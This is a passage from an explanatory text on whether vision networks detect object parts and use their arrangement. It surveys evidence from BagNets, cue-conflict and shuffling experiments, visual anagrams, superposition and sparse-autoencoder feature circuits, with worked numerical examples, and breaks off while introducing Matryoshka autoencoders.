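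## The view that networks add up local patches

If removing a unit lowers a class score, the network was using that unit, but it may not have mattered where in the image the unit responded. A classifier could detect eyes, snouts and fur and add up the evidence, like the toy unit that ignores position. It would then recognize a dog about as well after someone cut the photograph into pieces and shuffled them. On this view, part detectors may well exist, but the network makes little use of how the parts are arranged when it recognizes a whole object.

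### A classifier that ignores arrangement

In *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, Brendel and Bethge (2019) built networks called BagNets, which have to classify an image by adding up evidence from local patches. They started from ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer convolutional network, and replaced most of its 3-by-3 filters with 1-by-1 filters. A 1-by-1 filter combines channels at a single position, so it does not enlarge the receptive field. Even in the last convolutional layer, each neuron's receptive field is a patch only 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide, depending on the version, in an image 224 pixels wide.

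The network describes each patch by 2,048 numbers, and a weighted sum of these gives the patch's evidence for each class. It then averages the evidence over all the patches and applies softmax. Here is a made-up image with four patches:

| Patch | Evidence for "dog" | Evidence for "cat" |
|---|---|---|
| Left eye | 6 | 5 |
| Right eye | 6 | 5 |
| Snout | 9 | 1 |
| Fur | 3 | 3 |
| Average | 6 | 3.5 |

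The averages stay the same wherever the four patches are. Arrangement within a patch can still matter, for example the position of a pupil inside an iris. If the dog is small in the photograph, a 33-pixel patch may contain its whole face.

BagNets are surprisingly accurate. The table gives their top-5 accuracy on ImageNet, the share of images for which the right class is among the network's five highest scores. The figure for 9-pixel patches comes from Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*.

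| Patch width | Top-5 accuracy | Correlation with VGG-16's class scores |
|---|---|---|
| 9 pixels | 70.0% | 0.70 |
| 17 pixels | 80.5% | 0.79 |
| 33 pixels | 87.6% | 0.88 |

An ordinary ResNet-50 reaches 92.9 percent, and AlexNet does about as well as the BagNet with 17-pixel patches. A classifier can therefore label most ImageNet photographs correctly without any information about how distant parts fit together. Training rewards correct labels, so it puts only limited pressure on a network to learn that information.

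Brendel and Bethge also looked at which patches gave the most evidence. For animals, eyes and legs were important. Flamingos' beaks gave strong evidence for "flamingo", which made the network likely to confuse flamingos with storks. For the tench, a large fish, the best patches often showed human fingers, because anglers hold the fish up for the camera. A network can use eyes as evidence without ever assembling a face, so a heatmap that highlights eyes is not evidence that the network builds objects from parts.

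### How closely ordinary networks resemble a BagNet

Brendel and Bethge say the correlations in the table are only a first hint, because any two accurate classifiers tend to give similar scores. So they ran four more comparisons.

One study used texture synthesis, a procedure that makes a new image with nearly the same overall channel statistics as a photograph but a different layout. VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1 to 79.4 percent on these scrambled images, while people found many of them much harder to recognize. The procedure preserves statistics from a network's hidden layers, which probably makes the images easier for VGG-16 than for people. It also doesn't work for ResNets, for reasons researchers do not fully understand, so this result provides little evidence about other networks.

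Another comparison tested whether separate parts of an image contribute independently. In a BagNet, masking several well-separated regions lowers the class score S by the sum of the individual drops:

S(x) − S(x with all regions masked) = Σᵢ [S(x) − S(x with region i masked)]

Suppose masking an eye lowers a BagNet's class score by 2 points and masking the snout lowers it by 3. Masking both then lowers it by 5. In a network with a head detector that needs both parts, the score might fall by 4 points when either is masked, and still by only 4 when both are. Brendel and Bethge masked about a quarter of each image and calculated how well the change from masking regions together correlated with the sum of the changes from masking each one alone. VGG-16 showed few interactions between regions more than 30 pixels apart, but deeper networks showed more.

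This test measures whether the network adds up local evidence, which is slightly different from whether arrangement matters. A unit that responds only when two eyes and a snout are present, in any positions, violates the equation even though it ignores arrangement. A network could also satisfy the equation while giving an eye more weight in the upper half of the image.

The BagNet with 33-pixel patches tended to have low accuracy on the same classes as ordinary networks, though some classes may be difficult for any classifier.

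For the last comparison, they masked the 100 small squares that a BagNet rated most important, about 13 percent of the image. When the BagNet used 17-pixel patches, the average probability of the leading class fell to 0.15 in VGG-16, 0.26 in ResNet-50 and 0.37 in the deeper ResNet-152. Masking squares chosen by four standard methods caused smaller drops, even though those methods had full access to the tested network. Ordinary networks therefore depend on many of the same small regions as BagNets. But covering the eyes would also lower the probability given by a network that assembled a face from its parts, so the masking test cannot rule out that networks build objects this way.

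### Texture against shape

Geirhos and colleagues tested how networks classify an object whose surface matches one class and whose outline matches another. They used style transfer, which repaints one image with the surface patterns of another, to make 1,280 images, such as one of a cat with an elephant's skin. People saw each image for 300 milliseconds and chose among 16 categories. Four networks trained on ImageNet classified the same images.

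The percentages below cover only the answers that matched either the shape or the texture.

| | Answers matching the shape | Answers matching the texture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

GoogLeNet has the same design as InceptionV1, the network in which the circuits team found a dog-head circuit. Having such a circuit apparently does not stop a network from classifying by texture in most of these conflicts.

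The preference depends on training. Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that surface patterns no longer indicated the class. A ResNet-50 trained on these images followed shape in 81 percent of the conflicts, up from 22 percent. It reached 79.0 percent top-5 accuracy on the repainted images, whereas a BagNet limited to 9-pixel patches and trained on the same images reached 10.0 percent. A convolutional network can therefore learn to use larger shapes if its training data require it.

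Later work has weakened the claim about texture. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, point out that the "texture" in these images often includes colours and pieces of outline. The texture also fills the background, so there is more of it than of the shape. People answered by clicking on icons that showed silhouettes, which may have biased them towards shape. Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, tested the effect of the background directly. Removing the texture around the object made 86 networks look considerably more shape-biased, although the networks themselves had not changed. The increase was about as large as that from training on repainted images.

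Even a perfect version of the experiment would reveal little about part detectors. The animal textures were mostly patches of skin or fur, so the experiment tested whether networks relied on an animal's surface or its form. A network that detected an ear, two eyes and a tail and added them up would be using the shapes of these parts but not their arrangement.

### Silhouettes with rearranged parts

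Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, separated local pieces of outline from the overall shape. They first tested AlexNet and VGG-19, a deeper relative of VGG-16, on 40 black silhouettes on a white background. VGG-19 had the right class among its top five predictions for 20 of them and AlexNet for 15. VGG-19 did better on manufactured objects (13 of 20) than on animals (7 of 20). On line drawings of 40 objects, VGG-19 succeeded only twice and AlexNet once.

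The researchers then took six silhouettes that VGG-19 classified correctly and rearranged their parts, keeping most of the local contours. The correct class stayed in VGG-19's top five for five of the six. For the sixth, a shirt, the network output "sweatshirt". Ten people who saw each rearranged silhouette for one second recognized only 23 percent, and with unlimited time 37 percent. The researchers also did the reverse, keeping the overall shape but giving the outline jagged edges. People recognized these figures easily, but VGG-19 no longer classified them accurately.

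The contrast with people is striking, but the sample is tiny and only one of the six silhouettes, a camel, was an animal. Arrangement also had some effect on VGG-19, which gave the right class a probability 2.26 times as high, on average, when the figures were intact. The experiment shows that local contours were often enough for the network, but not whether any neuron responded to a camel's head or legs.

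Baker and Elder used a more systematic set of animal silhouettes in *Deep learning models fail to capture the configural nature of human shape* (2022). They cut each figure across the middle, flipped the lower half from left to right and rejoined the halves to make what York University calls "Frankensteins". Most of the local outline survives, but a bear's legs may point away from its head. According to AZoLifeSciences' *DCNNs are insensitive to object configuration* (2022), changes intended to make the networks more brain-like did not make them sensitive to configuration, and none of the networks accurately predicted people's answers on individual trials. Elder suggested that networks might need to learn a broader range of tasks than naming categories.

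Doshi and colleagues note that flipping half of a symmetric figure changes nothing and that black silhouettes can hide subtle differences. Silhouettes also lack eyes, so they can test the arrangement of heads and legs but not of the features within a face.

Kubilius, Bracci and Op de Beeck (2016) found more sensitivity to shape. In *Deep Neural Networks as a Computational Model for Human Shape Sensitivity*, they reported that networks trained on photographs respond to very small variations in shape and can explain people's judgements of shape on several test sets. Their networks classified about 40 percent of silhouettes correctly, similar to what Baker and colleagues found. The two groups disagree mainly about how to interpret this success, much of which local contours could explain.

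### Masking the eyes and noses of five dogs

The 2013 version of Zeiler and Fergus's paper includes an experiment on eyes that the 2014 conference version omits. They tested whether their network matched the same part across different photographs without being explicitly trained to. They covered the right eye in each of five photographs of dogs facing the camera, then the left eye, then the nose, and finally random parts of the dog.

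If xᵢ is the list of a layer's activations for dog i, and x̃ᵢ the list after masking, the change is

εᵢ = xᵢ − x̃ᵢ

They kept only the sign of each change and compared every pair of dogs:

Δ = Σ H(sign(εᵢ), sign(εⱼ)), for all i ≠ j

H is the Hamming distance, which counts the places where two lists differ. For example, if masking the left eye changes four features by +, +, −, − in one dog and +, +, +, − in another, the signs differ in one place out of four, a share of 0.25. A low value means the mask had a similar effect on different dogs. The published results appear to be shares of this kind.

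| Masked region | Layer 5 | Layer 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Right eye | 0.067 ± 0.007 | 0.069 ± 0.015 |
| Left eye | 0.069 ± 0.007 | 0.068 ± 0.013 |
| Nose | 0.079 ± 0.017 | 0.069 ± 0.011 |
| Random | 0.107 ± 0.017 | 0.073 ± 0.014 |

In layer 5, the last convolutional layer, covering an eye changed the features more consistently than covering a random region did. Zeiler and Fergus concluded that the network establishes some correspondence between parts. In layer 7, which is fully connected, the difference almost disappeared. They suggested that the upper layers may be distinguishing between dog breeds.

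The position of the masks could also explain these results. Layer 5 keeps separate values for different positions in the image, and left eyes lie in roughly the same place in frontal portraits. Masks over left eyes therefore affect similar positions in layer 5 each time, whereas random masks may affect different ones. This alone could make the eye results look more consistent, and it would also explain why the difference fades in layer 7, which has no map of positions. Covering the same spot on every dog's forehead would be a better control than random masks.

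If the result is right, it is evidence against the idea that networks use only texture, because layer 5 would respond to different dogs' eyes in much the same way. But networks could still be adding up patches, since covering an eye should also consistently change the response of a BagNet with a good eye detector. Because the measure combines a whole layer, it does not show whether one channel or a hundred produced the effect.

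### Shuffled photographs

Burgert and colleagues avoided conflicts between cues by removing one kind of information at a time. They used 50 photographs from each of 16 categories, most of which a ResNet-50 had classified with high confidence. They either cut each photograph into a 3-by-3 or 6-by-6 grid and shuffled the squares, or smoothed away fine texture while keeping most edges. Twenty people took the same test, seeing each image for 200 milliseconds. The table gives the share of original accuracy that remained.

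| | 3-by-3 shuffle | 6-by-6 shuffle | Texture smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% |
| Vision transformer (ViT) | 93% | 64% | 92% |
| CLIP transformer | 96% | 76% | 95% |

Smoothing the texture did much less damage to the basic ResNet-50 than the finer shuffle did, so Burgert and colleagues concluded that the network relies mainly on local shape. Modern training, which lasts longer and alters the images in more varied ways, made the same design much more robust. CLIP, which learned to match images with their captions, came closest to people.

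The coarse shuffle supports the view that networks add up patches, since it moves large pieces around and even the basic network lost only 17 percent of its accuracy. But people lost only 3 percent, so this result does not show that a network cannot use arrangement. An intact ear or wheel can be enough to identify an object among 16 categories.

The finer shuffle is harder to interpret because it damages the parts themselves. Its squares are about 37 pixels wide. In a 224-pixel image, under 3 percent of 33-pixel windows lie entirely within one square of the fine grid, compared with about 44 percent for the coarse grid. Even a BagNet would therefore lose much of its evidence. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that the new edges between squares may also disturb networks, and that some modern training methods resemble the shuffling.

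### The same pieces arranged as two animals

A better test would keep the pieces intact, so that the correct answer depends only on their arrangement. Doshi and colleagues did this with visual anagrams, pairs of pictures made from the same 16 square pieces. For example, the pieces form a wolf in one order and an elephant in another.

An image generator produced the pairs by starting from random noise and removing a little of it at each step, guided by text descriptions. Each time, it calculated one correction to make the picture more like a wolf and another to make the rearranged picture more like an elephant. It then moved the pieces of the second correction back to their original places and combined the two corrections. After many steps, the same pieces looked like a wolf in one order and an elephant in the other.

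The test has 72 pairs of pictures covering nine kinds of animal. A network's Configural Shape Score is the percentage of pairs in which it names both animals correctly. Random guessing would get about one pair in 81 right. A classifier that only counted the pieces would give both pictures the same answer, so it would never get a pair right.

| Network | Training | Pairs correct, of 72 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
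| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | Images matched with text | 56 | 77.8% |
| EVA-CLIP G/14 | Images matched with text | 56 | 77.8% |
| DINOv2-B/14 | Images without labels | 44 | 61.1% |
| ViT-B/16 | Labelled images | 17 | 23.6% |
| ResNet-50 | Labelled images | 12 | 16.7% |
| BagNet-33 | Labelled images | 4 | 5.5% |

The highest scorers among the 86 networks came close to people. All of them were vision transformers trained either on images matched with text or on images without labels. ImageNet accuracy does not explain the difference. SigLIP's ViT-B/16 and the one trained on labels classify about 75 and 76 percent of ImageNet photographs correctly with their first choice, but the SigLIP version solves more than three times as many anagrams. The two share an architecture, so the gap seems to come from training, which fits Elder's suggestion about broader tasks. But SigLIP also learned from different images,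 so its training objective may not be the only reason.

Training on repainted photographs had a large effect in the cue-conflict experiment but barely improved the anagram scores. A network can therefore learn to prefer shape over texture without getting much better at using arrangement. BagNets scored low on the anagrams, so networks are also unlikely to solve them from small clues along the seams between pieces.

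A high score shows that a network can use the arrangement of pieces when nothing else distinguishes the answers, but the network may not rely on it for ordinary photographs. CLIP, which is closely related to the top scorers, kept 76 percent of its accuracy after the 6-by-6 shuffle. Such networks can probably recognize an animal from a few distinctive pieces and use their arrangement when the pieces are ambiguous.

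Doshi and colleagues also investigated where in the network this happens. A transformer uses attention to combine information from different patches of the image. When they restricted attention in DINOv2's middle layers to patches no more than one or two steps away, its anagram score dropped sharply. Restricting attention to more distant patches made little difference. The ViT-B/16 trained on labels depended less on distant patches.

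They then compared the activations for pairs of pictures. In the early layers of EVA-CLIP, two pictures made from the same pieces had the most similar activations, even if they showed different animals. In the later layers, two pictures of the same animal had the most similar activations, even if they shared no pieces. In ResNet-50, shared pieces mattered most all the way to the final layer.

These results are good evidence that some current transformers combine distant pieces into a whole, but the pieces are arbitrary squares. The same square might form part of a wolf's muzzle in one picture and an elephant's leg in the other, so a network has to interpret it differently depending on its surroundings. A network that simply added up the responses of a fixed set of part detectors could not do that. Doshi and colleagues say that their test does not directly examine how objects are composed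 of parts. Their experiments restricting attention across whole layers suggest that the combining happens in the middle of the network, but they do not identify an eye or head detector there.

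## The view that parts are directions rather than neurons

AlexNet's channel 2, which responds to both dog faces and flowers, is one of many polysemantic neurons. Some researchers conclude from such cases that individual neurons are the wrong thing to examine. They think a network may represent eyes, wheels and heads cleanly, but as directions, each a weighted combination of many neurons. Network Dissection compared neurons only with random directions, so well-chosen directions might still match parts better than single neurons do.

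### How a polysemantic neuron defeats the search

Suppose a channel responds equally strongly to eyes and flowers, and a collection of photographs contains 100 eyes and 300 flowers. No threshold on the channel's response separates the two, so even if it detects every eye, three quarters of its detections are flowers, and its average precision (AP) for eyes is only about 25 out of 100.

Because this channel responds to both eyes and flowers, the other tests are also harder to interpret. A positive weight from it to a later channel that detects heads may be there to pass on the eye response, while another channel cancels the flower response, but the weight alone does not show this. Setting the channel to zero removes both responses, so the scores for animals and flowers may both fall.

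The search also fails if the network spreads its response to eyes over many channels, none of them reliable alone.

### More features than neurons

The superposition hypothesis explains polysemantic neurons by supposing that a layer represents more features than it has neurons. A layer with two neurons has room for only two perpendicular directions, but it can hold three features if they overlap a little:

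| Contents of the patch | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Eye | 1 | 0 |
| Wheel | 0 | 1 |
| Flower | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Eye and wheel together | 1 | 1 |

Neuron 1 alone seems to respond to both eyes and flowers, but the two neurons together distinguish all three features. However, the last row shows that an eye and a wheel together produce the same pattern as a flower, only stronger. This matters little if eyes and wheels almost never appear in the same patch, so superposition works best for features that are rarely active at the same time.

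Large layers have room for many more features. A layer of 1,024 neurons could hold many thousands, as long as only a few are active at each position. Two random directions in such a layer typically overlap by about 1/√1024, or 0.03, where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means identical, so reading one feature picks up about 3 percent of any other active feature. Ten other active features add a tolerable error of about 0.1, but a thousand add an error of about 1, which is as large as the signal.

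*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) offers another explanation for polysemantic neurons. It treats a concept as a set of examples, so the set of inputs that activates a neuron is itself a concept. A neuron that responds to tigers and cars is therefore polysemantic only relative to human vocabulary. The paper also cites Cammarata's argument that many apparently polysemantic neurons detect a single coherent pattern. Dog faces and flowers, for example, might share a dark centre with something radiating around it. Channel 2 would then contain one feature rather than two, though it would still be a poor eye detector.

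### What a sparse autoencoder does

If parts are directions, a researcher needs a way to find them without trying every possible set of weights. A sparse autoencoder does this by learning to describe a layer's activations with a few items from a long list. The standard form is

f = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Here x is the list of activations at one position of the image, f is the longer list of feature activations, and x̂ is the autoencoder's reconstruction of x. The W's are weights and the b's are biases. Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction. *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (Beattie, Stevens and colleagues, 2025) uses 16,384 features to describe 1,024 activations.

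Training adjusts the weights and biases to minimize

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁

The first term measures the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on the sum of the feature activations, weighted by λ. In the two-neuron example, the autoencoder could represent a flower, (0.7, 0.7), as 0.7 of the eye direction plus 0.7 of the wheel direction, or as 1 of the flower direction. Both reconstruct the activations, but the first has a total activation of 1.4 and the second only 1, so training favours the flower direction. Beattie and colleagues keep every direction at length 1, because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by making the directions long and the activations small.

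A common variant, called TopK, has no penalty. It keeps the k largest feature activations at each position and sets the rest to zero.

Neither version refers to object parts. An eye feature forms only if it helps reconstruct the activations efficiently, and eyes cover so few patches that they contribute little to the total error.

Geometry also limits which concepts a single feature can isolate. In the standard version, a feature is active on one side of a flat boundary and inactive on the other. Zhang and colleagues prove that one feature can separate a concept from everything else only if the smallest convex region containing the concept's examples does not overlap the smallest convex region containing all other examples. If the activations for eyes lay in the middle, surrounded by those for buttons, nostrils and fur, no single feature could isolate the eyes. Several features together could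 still isolate them if a patch counted as an eye only when all of those features were active.

### Searching for an eye feature

Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched for features in a convolutional classifier that classifies aircraft into 70 families with 92.2 percent accuracy. A search for eyes could follow similar steps and add a ranking method that Beattie and colleagues used.

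1. **Collect activations.** Choose a layer, run many photographs through the network and save the activations at each position. Sharma's layer has a 7-by-7 grid with 768 channels, so each photograph yields 49 lists of 768 numbers.
2. **Train the autoencoder.** Sharma used 8,192 features and λ = 0.01. The reconstruction preserved 99.8 percent of the variance in the activations of new photographs.
3. **Rank the features against eye masks.** Mark each patch as eye (y = 1) or not (y = 0). For each feature, fit p = σ(wf + b), where f is now that feature's activation, σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and p is the predicted probability of an eye. Choose the feature with the lowest average loss, −y log p − (1 − y) log(1 − p), then measure its AP on other photographs. With thousands of candidates, some will fit the first set well by luck.
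4. **Inspect the winner.** Look at patches from the whole range of its activation, not only the strongest.
5. **Ablate it.** Set the feature to zero, reconstruct the layer's activations and pass them on through the rest of the network.

The last step needs two controls, both of which Sharma used. Reconstruction is never perfect, so replacing x with x̂ may itself change the class score, and so may removing any feature. Suppose the score for "dog" is 10.0 with the original activations, 9.6 after reconstruction alone, 9.5 after reconstruction and removing a random feature, and 8.1 after reconstruction and removing the eye feature. The eye feature then accounts for about 1.5 of the total drop of 1.9.

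Sharma inspected 100 strongly activating features and selected eight for ablation. The eight included features for landing gear, cockpits, fuselage windows and the struts between a biplane's wings. Some were specific to one kind of aircraft, and several did not respond only to one part. One responded mainly to the rear landing gear of the Boeing 737 but also to the area around its engines. Sharma also found that the evidence for a class was often spread over several features and regions. These results are evidence that a classifier contains part features, but they do not show how common such features are, because Sharma chose the eight for being easy to interpret.

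### Curves that no single neuron detected

Researchers first used sparse autoencoders widely on language models. In 2024, Liv Gorton applied them to the five early layers of InceptionV1 that the circuits team had sorted into families. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* focuses on curves because the circuits team had already studied them closely. The known curve neurons did not cover some orientations well.

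Gorton tested the autoencoder's features on drawn curves of many orientations and radii. Some features closely matched the known neurons, and others responded to orientations that the known neurons did not cover. A search limited to individual neurons could not have found these other features, because the network represents them only as combinations of neurons.

The autoencoder also separated some mixed neurons. Channel 376 of mixed3b responds to boundaries with a preference for fur on one side, and the autoencoder seemed to divide it into a general boundary feature and a fur-specific one. Channel 359 responds to curves in two very different orientations. The autoencoder split it mainly into three features, one for each curve and a third that responded to both. Gorton suspected the third was a failure of the autoencoder and trained two more autoencoders with heavier sparsity penalties. As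 the penalty rose, the double-curve feature weakened and the single-curve features grew stronger.

This result supports the idea that channel 359 combines two features, but it also shows that the answer depends on a setting the researcher chooses. Gorton presents the findings as examples rather than a systematic survey, and none of them is an eye feature.

For mixed3a and mixed3b, Gorton trained each autoencoder on only one of the layer's parallel branches, expecting each feature to stay within the branch whose filter size suited it best. A later experiment on all the branches of mixed3b showed that many features spread across them. Even the most concentrated feature had only about 80 percent of its positive weight in the branch with 5-by-5 filters. The single-branch autoencoders therefore probably missed some features.

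### Fish anatomy without part labels

Beattie and colleagues tested features against human annotations on a much larger scale. They used DINOv3, a vision transformer trained without labels, so their results concern vision networks in general more than classifiers.

They first trained autoencoders on ImageNet photographs and checked the features against ADE20K, a collection of scenes in which people outlined objects and surfaces. For each of 151 categories, they measured the AP of the best-fitting feature, where 1 is perfect. The table compares the standard autoencoder with three older ways of decomposing activations. PCA finds the directions along which activations vary most, and SemiNMF represents each activation as a sum of learned patterns.

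| Method | Average AP | Categories with AP of at least 0.3 | Agreement among a feature's top 16 patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters (k-means) | 0.031 | 2.6% | 79.5% |
| PCA | 0.093 | 7.9% | 61.2% |
| SemiNMF | 0.088 | 7.9% | 69.6% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.224 | 26.4% | 74.8% |

The clusters have the most consistent top patches but by far the lowest AP. Someone choosing a method by looking at the top 16 patches would therefore pick the worst one, because those patches do not show how much of a category a cluster misses. The comparison shows that sparse autoencoders beat other decompositions, but it does not show that directions beat neurons, because it leaves out the network's own neurons.

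For the anatomy test, the researchers trained autoencoders on 56,300 images of fish and evaluated them on 4,600 others in which people had outlined ten body parts. The average AP over the ten parts was 0.543, and seven parts had a feature with an AP of at least 0.3. An earlier version of the paper reported an average of 0.610 and nine such parts. The researchers used the outlines only to select and score features, not to train the autoencoders.

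Beattie and colleagues show an eye feature but report no score for eyes. They found that the best feature for a body part scored higher when the part covered more patches, so eyes, which cover few, were probably among the harder parts. Their average is also not comparable with the 4.3 out of 100 for cat eyes in AlexNet's fifth layer, because they scored individual patches, did not require a box to fit the part, and used fish images that vary less than ordinary photographs.

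### Checking features against bird attributes

In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) tested whether features respond when one attribute of an image changes. They trained autoencoders on CLIP and DINOv2 summaries of whole images, including photographs of birds annotated with attributes such as breast pattern.

They began by matching features to attributes. A feature counts as active in an image if its value is above zero, and the match is scored by

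F₁ = 2PR / (P + R)

where P is precision and R is recall. Suppose ten birds have striped bellies, and one feature is active for five of them while another is active for the other five. Each feature has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5, so its F₁ is 0.67. If either feature is allowed to signal the attribute, F₁ rises to 1. The researchers' method builds such groups one feature at a time, each time looking for the feature that best covers what the group has missed. Groups of up to three features consistently matched attributes better than single features did.

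A match can still be a coincidence, because attributes of birds often occur together. To check, the researchers used an image editor to make pairs of pictures that differ in one attribute, such as by turning a plain breast into a spotted one. After this edit, the features matched to "spotted" should switch on and those matched to "plain" should switch off. If the "spotted" features switch on in 60 percent of pairs and the "plain" features switch off in 50 percent, with no changes in the wrong direction, the score is 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1 out of a possible 2. Untrained autoencoders scored close to zero, whereas some widely used measures of interpretability barely distinguished trained autoencoders from untrained ones.

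Larger autoencoders were not always better. With the TopK version on bird photographs, matching improved up to 2,048 features, but the score on edited pictures peaked early and then fell sharply. Many of the extra matched features apparently only occurred alongside an attribute. Klotz and colleagues recommend moderate sizes.

All the autoencoders matched attributes much less well than linear probes, which are weighted sums of the original activations, fitted using labels. Because a linear probe is a direction, the result supports the view that networks represent attributes as directions, but it also shows that sparse autoencoders often fail to isolate those directions. The test provides less evidence about part detectors, because every bird has a breast, and a feature can distinguish a spotted breast from a plain one without being able to find the breast.

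### When the strongest patch misleads

Attention mixes information from different patches, so a feature in a vision transformer may be most active at a patch that has little to do with what the feature detects. In *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) studied this in CLIP by tracing each activation back through the autoencoder and the transformer to estimate how much each image patch contributed.

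One of their features, which they call "Despair", depends on spilled pills together with a frowning face. In one picture it was most active on a patch of bare floor, so cropping that patch would have revealed nothing about the feature. Another feature needed eyes and a nose as well as an open mouth, so they describe it as a detector of roaring faces, although its strongest patches suggested that it detected only open mouths.

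To test their estimates, Han and colleagues added patches of the original image to a blank one, beginning with those their method rated most important. The feature's activation recovered more quickly than when they added patches in order of the feature's own activation, though the advantage was modest for features active in the expected place. An image made of a few patches on a blank background is unlike anything in CLIP's training data, but this applies equally to both orders.

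They also inspected the first 100 features in each layer by hand. Before layer 9, very few features were most active away from their cause, but in layer 22 about 14 percent were. These judgements are subjective, but if the figure is roughly right, most features are still active where you would expect.

Such displaced features would mislead a search for eye features. A feature caused by eyes but active on the background would score badly against eye masks. The search would also wrongly pick out a feature that depends on the muzzle but is most active on the eye, since it would score well against the masks and its top patches would show eyes. Covering the eyes and then the muzzle would show that this second feature depends on the muzzle.

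### Circuits between features

If directions are the right units, then circuits should connect directions rather than neurons. In Bozoukov's study of InceptionV1's middle layers, features for left-facing and right-facing animals in mixed4b lead to an animal-face feature in mixed4c. This resembles the two mirrored paths for dog heads that the circuits team found among neurons. But the face feature then leads to features for white fluffy fur and dogs' legs in mixed4d, so this circuit runs from a whole to parts. Bozoukov identified this single example by removing activations and looking for the largest effect in the next layer.

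*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) is a much more extensive study, covering three networks: a ViT trained on labelled images, CLIP and DINOv2. Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running total for each image patch, a list of numbers called the residual stream. The researchers trained TopK autoencoders on this stream throughout all three networks. They labelled 6,600 features by hand, including one in the label-trained ViT that responds to the foreheads of various animals. In a separate test, people rated features and neurons without knowing which was which, and they found features easier to interpret in every layer. Sixteen of the raters were not specialists.

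The researchers then estimated how much an earlier feature u affects the class score m through a later feature d:

I(u → d) = (∂m/∂d)(∂d/∂u)(u − u′)

Here u′ is the earlier feature's median activation. Suppose u is 5, u′ is 1, each unit of u raises d by 0.5, and each unit of d raises the class score by 2. The effect is then 2 × 0.5 × (5 − 1) = 4. The method selects the most important features in the last layer, then the features in the preceding layer that affect those most, and so on back to the first layer.

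To test a circuit, the researchers set every feature outside it to its median and measured how much of the class score remained. If the score is 10 for the full network, 9 for the circuit alone, and 2 with every feature at its median, the circuit preserves (9 − 2)/(10 − 2), or 87.5 percent. The table shows averages over circuits of different sizes for 1,500 ImageNet photographs.

| Circuit | Labelled ViT | DINOv2 | CLIP |
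|---|---|---|---|
| Best circuit of neurons | 61.4% | 42.8% | 32.4% |
| Random circuit of features | 30.2% | 27.5% | 27.0% |
| Best circuit of features | 94.1% | 85.1% | 82.3% |

This is the clearest evidence that directions describe a network's computation more compactly than neurons do, at least in transformers. The same method found a path from colour contrasts to lines to curves, much like the one in InceptionV1, so curve detection probably works similarly in very different networks.

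It is less clear whether the circuits join parts into wholes. In the circuit for "Granny Smith", features for green come first, features for round shapes appear around layer 6, and a feature specific to Granny Smith apples appears in layer 9. Colour and shape are properties of the whole apple, so this circuit combines properties rather than parts.

The circuit for "freight car" is a better example. A freight-car feature in layer 10 receives input from features for wheels, containers and graffiti in layer 9. Graffiti is not a part of a freight car, but freight cars in ImageNet often have it. When the researchers removed the spurious feature they had identified for each of seven classes, such as graffiti for freight cars, the network became better at telling real examples from pictures that contained only the misleading clue. Its score rose from 0.854 to 0.904 (1 is perfect), while its accuracy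 on ImageNet barely changed. They did not report removing the wheel feature, so the evidence for the link from wheels to freight cars is the estimate from the equation.

The circuit also does not show that the wheels have to be under the container. To keep the calculation manageable, the researchers averaged each feature's activation over all the patches of the image, which discards the arrangement. The network does seem to have the information it would need to use arrangement, since some features respond to particular positions in the image, and one feature in layer 3 combines them with other evidence to detect the left side of an object. But the averaged circuits would look the same whether the network checked how the parts of a freight car were arranged or only added up the evidence from each part. The roaring-face feature in CLIP likewise depends on eyes and a nose, but Han and colleagues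 did not test whether it still responds when those parts are rearranged.

### Are the features in the network or in the method?

Critics doubt that a sparse autoencoder reveals a network's own features. Beattie and colleagues acknowledge that the learned features can differ between training runs. Training starts from random weights, and many different sets of directions may reconstruct the activations about equally well. A researcher might find a good eye feature in one run and none in another, even though the network being studied is the same. A sensible precaution is to train several autoencoders and trust only the features whose directions recur in most of them.

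The size of the autoencoder also affects which features it finds. Klotz and colleagues describe feature splitting, in which one concept breaks up into several narrower features. A larger autoencoder might replace a feature for striped bellies with one for stripes and another for bellies, or an eye feature with separate ones for different animals. This makes it hard to say how many features a network has, because the count depends partly on the size the researcher chooses.

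Feature absorption is a bigger problem for anyone looking for a part detector. A general feature does not activate on certain examples because a more specific feature activates instead. The sparsity penalty encourages this by favoring lower total activation. Suppose a patch with a bicycle wheel contains 1 unit of a "wheel" direction and 1 unit of a perpendicular "bicycle" direction. Two separate features describe it with a total activation of 2, while a single "bicycle wheel" feature, pointing halfway between the two directions, describes it with √2, or about 1.4. The autoencoder therefore uses the specific feature and leaves the general one at zero. If 200 of 1,000 wheels belong to bicycles, the "wheel" feature can detect at most 80 percent of the wheels, although it looks perfect in the patches that activate it most.

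Matryoshka autoencoders address this by changing the loss. At each training step, the autoencoder must reconstruct the activations several times, using only the first m features for various values of m:

Σ_m ‖x − x̂_(0:m)‖² + λ‖f‖₁

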